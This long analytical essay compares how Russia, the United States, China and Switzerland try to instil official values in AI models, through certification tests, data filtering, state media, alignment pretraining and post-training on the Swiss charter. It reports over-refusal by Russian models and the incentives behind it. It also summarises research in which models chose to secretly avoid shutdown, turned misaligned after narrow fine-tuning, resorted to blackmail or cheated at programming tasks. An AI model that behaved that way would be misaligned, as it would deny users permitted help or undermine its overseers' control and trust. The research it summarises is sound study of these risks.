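1. The developer discloses the model's architecture and number of parameters, confirms that its servers are in Russia, and gives the institute unlimited access to the model.
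2. The institute puts test tasks to the model and assesses the answers with the help of reference data, partly using model judges.
3. The developer takes the institute's opinion to the digital ministry and applies for a status.
4. The ministry checks the documents and asks the security agencies for their approval.
5. A government commission makes the final decision, and the ministry enters successful models in a public register.

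This is more definite than the August scheme. One laboratory is likely to be more consistent than several, and the federal budget would fund it, so it would have no commercial reason to please developers. But the institute specialises in software and would apply someone else's interpretation of the values. The security agencies and the commission could also reject a model the institute had approved.

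Reference answers would make the judges' work much easier. Suppose a user asks about the secret protocol of 1939, in which Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland. One judge might think an accurate answer serves historical memory, which is on the Russian list, while another might think it belittles the country's past. If the institute has an approved answer, both judges can compare the model's answer with it and will probably agree. But they couldn't use that approved answer to judge a response about the Soviet invasion of Finland a few months later.

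So the choice of questions and reference answers matters more than the choice of institute. In August, it was still undecided who would choose them. Developers had proposed a commission of officials, businesses and expert organisations, according to Meduza's *Yandex reportedly developed a test to measure AI’s ‘spiritual and moral values.’* (2026). Such a commission could interpret the Russian list as a court interprets a law, especially if it published its reasons.

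The newspaper Kommersant reported that the technology company Yandex had proposed the test to the government. Yandex denied this, telling the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that it had only taken part in a discussion and argued for an open dataset. The Federal Security Service (FSB) wanted to keep the dataset secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Businesses replied that a secret test would slow development.

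The November draft seems to favour the businesses, since the test tasks would be public and the institute would update them at most once a year. But the FSB's argument was reasonable, because developers would have at least a year to rehearse the same tasks, whereas Chinese companies must update theirs every month.

### Films under the same list

Russian officials already apply the traditional values to films. A law that Putin signed in July 2025 lets the Culture Ministry refuse or withdraw a film's distribution licence if the film discredits the values or promotes their denial. The rule took effect on 1 March 2026 and covers streaming services as well as cinemas.

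Producers complained that the wording was too vague for them to know what they could film. Stories need conflict, and a drama about a father who abandons his children necessarily shows a family that isn't strong. One official could decide that the film discredits the family, while another could praise it for showing the damage he does. The list also includes both mercy and justice, and many crime films are about choosing between them.

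A film has a fixed text, so an official who objects to it can point to a scene, and the producer can argue about the scene or cut it. A model may give different answers to the same question. Its developer can't send the ministry everything it might produce, and the institute can ask it only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. The ministry could still help with the test by publishing its film refusals with reasons, which would give the commission writing the reference answers real decisions about what discredits a family or the Fatherland.

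### Models that decline to answer

Russian models were cautious before the AI law existed. In 2025, researchers at Ghent University in Belgium asked 14 models from Russia, China and Western countries about political figures in the six official UN languages. They distinguished between "hard censorship" (such as refusals and error messages) and "soft censorship" (leaving out or playing down important facts). Yandex's model and GigaChat, which belongs to the state-controlled bank Sberbank, showed the most political censorship of the 14. The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'* reports that these two models often responded that they couldn't discuss a topic or suggested looking elsewhere.

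Earlier laws about "extremism", "foreign agents" and the war in Ukraine probably explain these refusals, because they had already made some political answers risky for a Russian company. The 2026 law can't have caused the refusals. Political figures are an unusually sensitive subject, so the study is poor evidence of how the models would answer questions about mercy or creative work.

But the new check could well lead to more refusals. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) argues that developers may go beyond what the law strictly requires, for example by declining requests, omitting disputed facts or using official terms. The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a developer gains g from an acceptable answer and loses L from one that officials hold against the model, and that p is the chance that officials object. If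 a refusal costs nothing, answering is worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × g > p × L, or p < g / (g + L)

If a failed answer does 99 times as much harm as an acceptable one does good, the developer should refuse whenever the chance of an objection is above 1%. Vague criteria raise the developer's estimate of that chance, even for answers that no official would object to. A clear rule brings the estimate close to zero for most questions.

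A test can count refusals as failures, as one of China's does. A Russian test that accepted refusals would reward the behaviour the Ghent researchers found, and a model could earn its status without displaying any of the seventeen values. Some officials may be content with that. In April 2026 Alexander Shoitov, a deputy digital development minister, said that AI should have censorship mechanisms at both input and output to block certain questions. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, seems to want something more distinctive. He spoke of giving Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

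### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. It sets conditions on which language models federal agencies may buy, but it isn't a list of national values. A company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

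Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis. It must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

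The order's examples are fairly clear. One is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Two raters with different politics could agree that a picture of George Washington was historically wrong.

Raters would find it harder to agree about an explanation. Suppose a civil servant asks a model why white American families have more wealth on average than black ones, and part of the answer is about federal housing policy in the 1930s, which made it much harder for black families to get mortgages. The history is well documented, so one rater could pass the answer as accurate. But another could fail it for using the idea of "systemic racism", which the order associates with DEI. A model that left out the housing policy to be safe would arguably breach the first principle.

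### Is neutrality defined?

Critics objected that the order does not define neutrality. As an example of dogma, it names one ideology, held by the administration's opponents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the order a threat to civil liberties. A few months before the order, a group of researchers including the political scientist Jennifer Pan, who also studied the Chinese models' refusals, argued that complete political neutrality in AI is impossible, though developers can approximate it in various ways.

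One approximation is to treat opposing sides alike. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same political subject from opposite sides. If a user who asks for an essay in favour of a tax cut gets three careful paragraphs, a user who asks for an essay against it should get much the same. A rater can check this without deciding who is right about tax. The approach works less well when one side relies on a false claim, because equal treatment then conflicts with truth-seeking.

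The government handled the problem of definition mostly by asking for disclosure. The order told the White House's Office of Management and Budget to avoid being too prescriptive and to give companies latitude in how they complied. It also let companies meet the requirement for openness about ideological judgments by disclosing information such as a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its specification or the results of evaluations.

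Under the budget office's December 2025 guidance, agencies should obtain at least a company's acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that breach the principles. Agencies that need more can ask about training, tests for bias and the controls that customers have over the model. The guidance includes no test questions or passing score, which makes it easier for a small company to comply and avoids having an official decide what a neutral answer about abortion would be. But an agency may have all the documents and still not know whether the model is neutral.

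Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, proposed a standard AI clause that included the neutrality requirement. It would spare companies from negotiating the wording with each agency, but it would repeat the principles without clarifying what they mean.

### How the two compare

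| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A federal law, with the checking procedure still in draft | An executive order and budget office guidance |
| When it applies | When a developer seeks sovereign or national status | When a federal agency buys a language model |
| What it refers to | Seventeen values in a presidential decree | Two principles, with DEI as the named example of dogma |
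| Who checks | A state institute, then the ministry, security agencies and a government commission | Each agency, mostly from the company's documents and users' reports |
| What a developer can lose | Status, state support and possibly access to whole fields | The contract, plus the cost of removing the model |

Russia's scheme has a firmer legal basis than the American order, which a later president could revoke alone. But the meaning of the Russian test also depends heavily on Russia's president, because the values come from a presidential decree. Putin or a successor could add an eighteenth value without asking the Duma to change the AI law.

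The Russian rules will be closer to a specification than the American ones if the institute gets its reference answers, because developers could then train on the approved answers. American companies have more freedom to decide what neutrality means, but must explain their choice if an agency asks.

Both systems give developers some reason to be too careful. In the United States, a company that fails to correct a breach can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal, so it might train the model to avoid the subject of race even in answers where the history matters. But the truth-seeking principle counts against evasive answers, and an agency is unlikely to renew a contract for an assistant that won't discuss housing statistics. A company can also protect itself by disclosing how it handles political subjects. A Russian developer seeking a status has less leeway, because the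 security agencies must approve the application and an awkward answer about the war could matter more to them than many useless ones.

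## Does selecting the training data instil the listed values?

Russian and American officials examine a model after its developer has finished it. A state could act much earlier by influencing which texts the model learns from.

A developer can change a collection of training texts in three ways. Removing texts leaves gaps, because a model can't repeat a fact that never appeared in its training data. Adding texts, which someone may have to write for the purpose, introduces new claims and examples. The developer can also keep every text but use some kinds more often. For instance, if 1% of the documents come from government newspapers, using each of those five times raises their share to 5 / (5 + 99), or 4.8%.

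### Teaching a filter the list

A developer has to sort documents before removing or reweighting them, and nobody can sort a billion web pages by hand. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. A language model drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 specialist documents. Any training document containing at least two of the keywords went to a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text is to belong to the unwanted kind. In the last part of the training data, the keywords alone would have removed 9.4% of the documents, but almost half of those passed the classifier and were kept.

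A ministry would also need labelled examples to train its classifier, and its labellers could disagree about a newspaper column on the mosque ban, just as the two raters did. The classifier would learn whichever interpretation was adopted and apply it to millions of documents that nobody has looked at.

O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using an existing test of biological knowledge to define what they wanted to remove. They acknowledge that drawing such a boundary for a real product usually leaves grey areas. The test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a ministry would have to produce an equivalent for harmony or mercy.

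Under China's 2024 draft rules for training data, translated in CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* (2025), companies should keep at least 10,000 keywords and update them weekly. The draft requires 200 keywords for each of the eight prohibitions and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These total 2,500, so companies can decide what most of the keywords cover. Their classifiers must address all 29 listed risks, but the draft sets no limit on how often a classifier may be wrong.

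Even a fairly accurate filter removes mostly innocent documents if breaches are rare. Suppose that 2% of a million documents breach the list, and that a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | In breach | Not in breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 19,000 | 49,000 | 68,000 |
| Kept | 1,000 | 931,000 | 932,000 |

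Only about 0.1% of the remaining documents breach the list, which a minister could fairly call a success. But of the 68,000 documents removed, 49,000 (72%) did not breach it.

The 5% of innocent documents lost probably wouldn't be a random sample, because a filter makes most of its mistakes on texts that resemble the forbidden ones. A random loss of that size would do little harm, but a filter for religious hatred might remove histories of persecution and posts in which victims quote the abuse they received. A filter for disrespect towards the family might remove advice for women leaving violent husbands. O'Brien and colleagues mention cultural bias among the known difficulties of filtering web text.

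The overall error rate can hide this. Suppose that 3% of the innocent documents come from one religious minority and the filter wrongly flags 20% of them. It then removes 5,880 of the minority's documents, which make up 12% of all its mistakes, while its overall rate of false alarms stays at 5%. As a result, a larger share of what the model learns about the community comes from outsiders. If a ministry kept the removed documents, it could detect this by having people from different communities check a sample.

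### Facts are easier to remove than attitudes

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on biology, scoring no better than chance on one version of the biology test. They also largely resisted relearning the biology when the researchers trained them on about 300 million words and word pieces of specialist text. But the filtered models could use the relevant passage when the researchers included it in the question, so a chatbot with a search engine could look up the missing information.

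A state could probably use filtering to keep a model ignorant of a narrow subject, such as the details of a banned organisation. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts because only a small share of documents contain them. It is less suited to values, because a tendency, such as rudeness or adherence to a set of principles, doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere in the training data.

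Removing bad examples can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams' experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. One explanation is that a model has to recognise an insult to avoid it. If so, a model that had never seen contempt for women might be worse at upholding equality. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers also reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

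### What scripted news does to a model

Governments already influence training data by publishing a lot of free text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official study app. They looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched.

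The researchers tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open American model that had seen little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news from similar dates and on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave all three the same post-training in English. When asked about China in Chinese, the first version, after only 6,400 scripted articles, gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect, so the scripting mattered as well as the language.

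When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version of the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages said it is. The version trained on as many scripted articles denied it and called China's socialist system a form of democracy that reflects "people's democracy". This second version had apparently picked up the Party's meaning of democracy, a value on the Chinese list, without anyone writing it a definition. This is the best evidence here that a state can teach a model its own meaning of a value by choosing the training texts. But it is a single example, and the other questions measured favourability towards leaders and institutions, which isn't on the list.

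Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Waight and colleagues also tested models on 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English.

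Those comparisons can't rule out other differences between languages, and the companies don't disclose their training data. The team also ran the audits in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now old. But Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates.

The web pages that developers collect also include other governments' media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. In English web collections, the share of state-media pages that came from outlets with a government-controlled editorial line rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

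A developer who wants to keep such material out can filter by publisher. The Latvian company Tilde filtered state propaganda out of its model's Russian data, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which cites a Latvian regulator's decisions restricting domains linked to Russian state media. Two people could apply a list of domains without disagreeing, which is an advantage over a list of values. However, only 12% of the Chinese documents that matched state wording came from known government or news domains, so such a list would miss most of the copies.

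Censorship filters out some of the text before a developer collects anything. *TildeOpen LLM* argues that Russia's restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" have made one view of gay rights disproportionately common on Russian web pages. Even a representative sample of those pages will therefore over-represent the state's view of the family, whether or not most Russians share it.

The choice of encyclopedia used for training can also affect which users' political positions a model adopts. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes copies of a Chinese model, Qwen3-8B, trained on matched political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. In simulated debates, the original model and the Wikipedia version adopted the positions of left-wing users relatively more readily, while the Grokipedia version adopted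 those of right-wing users relatively more readily, especially those of the radical right.

### Writing new texts about good behaviour

A state that finds too few suitable texts can commission some. The most direct test of this idea, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), concerns how an AI should behave. The researchers suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from articles and stories about AI misbehaving. They trained four versions of a model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented news stories, papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI in these behaved well for one version and badly for the other.

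Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or secretly avoiding it. The added texts covered situations like those in some of the questions but not in others. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action before post-training:

| Training text | Situations covered by added texts | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
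| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the subject, and the improvement extended to situations the stories didn't cover. It also lasted through post-training. When both versions had the same post-training and were told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Adding the stories only in the last 1% of pretraining gave much of the benefit, so a state could try this on an existing model without paying to train one from scratch.

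These effects are large, but choosing between two prepared answers is an easy test, and most people would agree which answer was the good one. Stories about harmony would need to make it equally clear which character had behaved well.

OpenAI then trained a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, on the stories, followed by mathematics, coding and other reasoning. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, the multiple-choice results went in the same direction as before, but with smaller differences. In open conversation and in tasks where the model acted as an agent, stories about good and bad AI led to similar scores overall. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on stories about bad AI did better. OpenAI suggests that either kind of story may make the issue more noticeable to the model. The study used only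 one set of stories and left out safety training, so other texts or another training sequence might work better.

An experiment with a single value also had mixed results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 invented reports that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, while a model trained on compassionate answers to users' questions scored 40%. In a related experiment, training on texts about animals also increased compassion towards people, although the texts never mentioned people. A state might hope that training on texts about mercy would generalise in the same way.

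The comparison was uneven because the first model learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. Its advantage also wore off after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, with the two models scoring 52.2% and 51.7%.

The score also depended on which model wrote the reports. When the models used the same templates, reports by one of Google's models led to a score of 46.7%, while those by models from xAI and Anthropic led to 37.3% and 38.4%, respectively. If a ministry asked a foreign model to write its stories about patriotism, they might have a weaker effect than it expected or convey a different idea of patriotism.

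### Familiar values in the wrong order

Selecting texts can leave a model without certain facts, teach it official phrases, and change its tone towards a government. But a model can list and praise all twelve Chinese values and still rank them in an order the Party would reject.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One model learned from documents about dispatchers who follow a charter. Under the charter, each job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year or, if two are tied, to the one that has waited longer. Another learned from documents about dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew.

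Both models were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the price later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So added texts can determine which of two aims a model puts first, at least in a simple world where later training doesn't contradict them.

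The result was fragile. The researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew won although the charter favoured another. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had learned from 190 million words and word pieces of documents about it. It could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so an official would not have discovered the change by asking the model about its values.

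The charter's rules also carried over poorly when the practice examples didn't demonstrate them. Baines and colleagues left two of the seven clauses out of those examples. A model that had learned from documents about the charter followed the two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't seen the documents. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. They note that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used, but an official values list consists almost entirely of clauses without worked examples.

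Including more texts about one value than another does not necessarily teach a model to rank that value higher. A developer could use twice as many texts about liberty as about harmony, for example, but many texts about liberty argue for limiting it, and a model can learn more arguments about liberty without giving it priority.

Researchers know little about how the balance of opinions in post-training data affects the trained model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that earlier work didn't systematically measure this effect for two groups' opinions. Even a precise answer for two groups would not show how to make a model rank twelve values in a given order.

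No experiment described here has trained a model to rank a whole list of values in a chosen order and keep that ranking through ordinary post-training. The charter experiment suggests that a state would need to include many worked cases in the training data, such as a street preacher outside a mosque, and make clear which value takes priority in each.

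## Does post-training on a written list make a model follow it?

After pretraining, a developer can use a list of values much more directly, by having people or a model score answers against it. This can still fail in three ways: the scores may not reflect the list, training may not make the model behave in line with the scores, and users may later undo the training's effects. Switzerland's national model is an unusually well-documented example because its developers published their charter, data and code along with it.

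### The Swiss AI Charter

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They trained it from scratch, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, explain that standard preference data generally don't account for the values of a particular population, so the team wrote a charter of its own. It takes up a little more than two pages and has 68 numbered clauses in 11 articles:

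| Article | One thing it requires of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | Putting accuracy before style |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning standards | Separating verified facts from opinion |
| 3. Respectful communication | Not taking sides too soon |
| 4. Preventing harm | Refusing requests that involve violence or crime |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | Choosing the least invasive option |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | Sending users to a doctor or lawyer when they need one |
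| 7. Collective decision-making | Preferring consensus and local solutions |
| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | Avoiding paternalism |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | Considering later generations |
| 10. Human agency | Leaving final decisions to people |
| 11. AI identity and limits | Stating that it is an AI |

Researchers wrote the charter, so it isn't strictly an official values list. But it draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and federalism, and it is much closer to a specification than the British or Chinese list.

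Article 5 has rules for conflicts between principles. The AI should avoid established harms before pursuing uncertain benefits, be wary of irreversible steps, and preserve as much as possible of the principle it overrides. In the dispute about the preacher near the mosque, a judge applying these rules might favour an answer that suggests trying to move him down the street before banning him. But under Article 7 the AI should prefer local solutions, which helps the council. Article 3 distinguishes defending fundamental rights from taking "contested partisan positions", but both raters in that example thought they were defending a fundamental right.

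### What 163 residents approved

Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online platform and a laboratory at ETH, and included only the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Respondents read each article in full and answered whether chatbots should follow it, on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". The researchers report that, excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% of answers were positive, although the 11 figures in their table average 96.4%. Even the least popular article, on professional boundaries, got 92.6%.

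This is good evidence that few residents object to the charter, and it is more than most governments have collected about their own lists. But the question was easy to say yes to. Few people want a chatbot to be inaccurate or rude, and because respondents judged one article at a time, they never had to trade one value off against another.

In a second task, they ranked the articles by importance. Knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin. Collective decision-making, long-term orientation and the resolution of value conflicts came lower. Collective decision-making, with its preference for consensus and gradual change, is probably the most distinctively Swiss article, and in hard cases a judge most needs the rules for resolving conflicts.

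Most of the other articles would suit a chatbot in any democracy. Under the first clause, responses should be "helpful, harmless, and honest", a formula American developers were already using. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the results give them confidence that the charter captures "shared Swiss values". The survey is better evidence that the values are shared than that they are distinctively Swiss. The team could test whether they are distinctively Swiss by putting the same questions to people in Austria or Brazil. If people there approved of the articles just as often, the charter would still be popular in Switzerland, which may be all a government needs.

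Residents who approve of every article could also disagree about whether an answer follows them. Suppose a user asks whether Swiss voters' 2009 ban on building new minarets was fair, and the model says the ban discriminated against Muslims. One resident could say the answer complies with Article 4, which covers discrimination, while another could say it violates Article 7, which requires neutral information that doesn't distort democratic debate. The survey asked about principles, not sample answers, so it can't show how often this would happen.

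### A Chinese judge for a Swiss charter

The charter influenced training mainly through a model judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The process worked roughly as follows:

1. Qwen sorted a collection of training questions into controversial and non-controversial ones. The team added some from other sources and ended up with 72,698 controversial questions, about 16% of the total.
2. Five Llama and Qwen models answered the controversial questions while playing various characters, one of them based on the charter. Apertus wrote ten more answers to each question.
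3. Qwen read the whole charter, a question and one answer, and rated the answer from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) without giving reasons.
4. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave to each. If Qwen put 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the answer scored 7.4.
5. Qwen compared the five best answers in pairs to put them in order.

A general-purpose reward model, instead of this judge, scored the answers to the other 84% of the questions, on the assumption that people everywhere mostly agree about what makes a good answer to a factual or technical question. The assumption is reasonable, but Qwen's sorting of the questions was imprecise. Its labels matched those of human volunteers 73% of the time, and the volunteers were unanimous about only 52% of the questions.

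A single rating also has to cover all 68 clauses. An accurate but partisan answer could get the same score as a neutral but careless one, and the model could raise its score by writing more clearly without becoming more neutral.

To check Qwen as a judge, the team had Qwen itself make a good answer steadily worse, for example by adding wrong dates, typos or contradictions, and then score each version. The scores should have fallen each time. The instructions asked for answers that were "objectively worse in quality, not just different in content", with flaws that were hard to miss. This check can show that Qwen notices bad writing and bad reasoning, which Articles 1 and 2 cover, but not that it understands neutrality or consensus as Swiss residents do, because the answers weren't deliberately varied in that way.

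The judge's origin could matter on a few subjects. On questions about Taiwan, for instance, Qwen might rate an answer as neutral because it is close to the Chinese government's position. The published check would not reveal such a slant, but a Swiss panel could look for one by rating a few hundred of the same answers.

### How the scores changed the model

The team trained Apertus on the scores with a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). It adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all questions x and answers y:

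loss = [R(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]²

- R(x, y) is the answer's rank: the share of Apertus's own ten original answers that scored no higher than this one.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model would have given this answer before this stage, and π(y|x) is the probability now.
- β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. A smaller β lets it move further.
- Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

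In words, the loss is zero when the change in an answer's probability matches its rank. Setting the bracket to zero gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(R/β) / Z

With a β of 0.5, chosen here to keep the numbers small, Z is about 3.19. An answer that ranks at 0.9 should become about 1.9 times as likely as before, and one that ranks at 0.1 about 0.38 times as likely. The Apertus team divided β by the length of the answer, which reduced β to about 0.03 on average and pushed the model much harder towards high-ranking answers.

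QRPO can learn from one answer at a time, unlike methods that learn from pairs. But it ranks each answer against Apertus's original answers. Suppose all ten original answers about the minaret ban take sides. The least partisan one still gets the top rank of 1. A neutral answer from another model also gets a 1, so training doesn't favor it over the partisan one, even if the judge scored it much higher.

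### Did Apertus follow the charter?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the finished model on dozens of benchmarks, but their evaluation includes no score for adherence to the charter, either before or after this training. The first Apertus therefore shows that a public institution can train a model on a written charter, but not how much the charter changed the model's behaviour.

Some of the tests roughly match individual articles. HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, is relevant to Article 4. The 70-billion-parameter version complied with 10.3% of direct requests and 36.2% of requests that used known tricks to get around its refusals. There is no figure from before the training, so nobody can tell whether the charter helped. The team also had Qwen write test questions from Article 4, covering nine kinds of risk, but not from the other ten articles.

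SwitzerlandQA, the benchmark most specific to Switzerland, tests knowledge of subjects such as geography, history and insurance. The large Apertus model got 67.2% right, and Meta's Llama 3.3, an American model of the same size, got 74.3%. Right answers here, as on Australia's citizenship test, are weak evidence of commitment to the country's values.

The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) announced a new version of Apertus on 24 July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a post-training sequence that ends with a separate stage for the charter. This stage uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs rather than those of a stronger model. Only the smaller model went through this stage, so the more powerful one was released without it.

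Version 1.5 makes the charter's effect easier to study because Xu and colleagues have published a saved copy of the model from each stage of post-training, including the smaller model just before the charter stage. Anyone with enough computing power can put the same questions to the copies from before and after that stage and see what changed. A model judge's scores would still depend on how it interprets the charter, but residents could rate the two sets of answers instead.

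### Fine-tuning may settle the matter first

The team had fine-tuned Apertus on about four million example conversations before the judge scored anything. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that this earlier stage largely determines what values a model expresses. The researchers repeatedly asked four small Llama and Qwen models 550 questions during post-training, covering 11 subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral, and its labels matched the researchers' own 92% of the time on the 100 answers they checked.

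The choice of examples had a large effect. When the researchers trained the smallest Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. People mostly use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach a view on immigration.

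WildChat also supplied 298,556 of the examples used to fine-tune the first Apertus. The Swiss charter supplied only 226, or about one for every 1,300 from WildChat. If Apertus avoids taking sides on political questions, this may come from GPT-3.5's caution as much as from the charter's articles on neutrality. Both explanations predict similar answers, and only comparing the model before and after each stage could distinguish them.

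Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in two Gemini models. The production versions behaved much like versions that had only pretraining and fine-tuning on examples when tested on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not apply to other companies' models.

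Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing objectionable examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, so a state may not be able to rely on this method. The traits it investigates include confusion about dates and a tendency to resort to blackmail in one highly contrived test.

### Scores need a real difference in values

Later training on preferences did less in the study by Bhatia and colleagues. They applied three common methods to two popular sets of paired answers and describe the changes as minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The preferred and rejected answers in these sets mostly differed in style or length and seldom in the position they took, so most pairs couldn't teach a model a value.

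The researchers then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting answer was always the preferred one, the results for immigration depended heavily on the method:

| Training method | Change in support for immigration |
|---|---|
| PPO, which uses a reward model and penalises drift from the starting model | None |
| SIMPO, which stops pushing once the preferred answer is far enough ahead | +15 points |
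| DPO, which learns directly from the pairs | +53 points |

The pairs were the same in all three cases, so even perfectly consistent ratings don't guarantee a particular result. When the researchers marked the answers opposing immigration as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward that position, which it had rarely taken after fine-tuning. A state whose values resemble those in the fine-tuning data can easily reinforce them, but one that wants collectivism from a model that learned from American conversations will need clearer examples and possibly a different method.

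Bhatia and colleagues did not test QRPO. The Apertus team did at least have the models play different characters to get varied answers to its controversial questions, which should have given the judge real differences to score. Wu and colleagues also improved two models' scores by training them on questions derived from Chinese rules of thumb, but the scores came from a multiple-choice test of moral judgement, which is easier than an open conversation about a disputed subject.

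### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training can also change values that nobody meant to change. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) write in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that nobody understands language models well enough to predict the effects of fine-tuning.

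Post-training can have a large effect on a model's answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answers about 28% of the time from a deliberately fine-tuned model. The same model gave none in 400 answers before the fine-tuning.

These experiments used plainly bad behaviour, whereas a list of national values consists mostly of good things. The risk comes from how a government applies the list. If it rewards a model for denying a well-documented massacre in the name of patriotism, the model might learn to protect the country's reputation on that one subject, but it might also learn that deceiving users is acceptable. The experiments make the second outcome plausible, though none tested a patriotic falsehood. Anyone training a model on politically sensitive answers should therefore test its honesty on unrelated subjects such as medicine.

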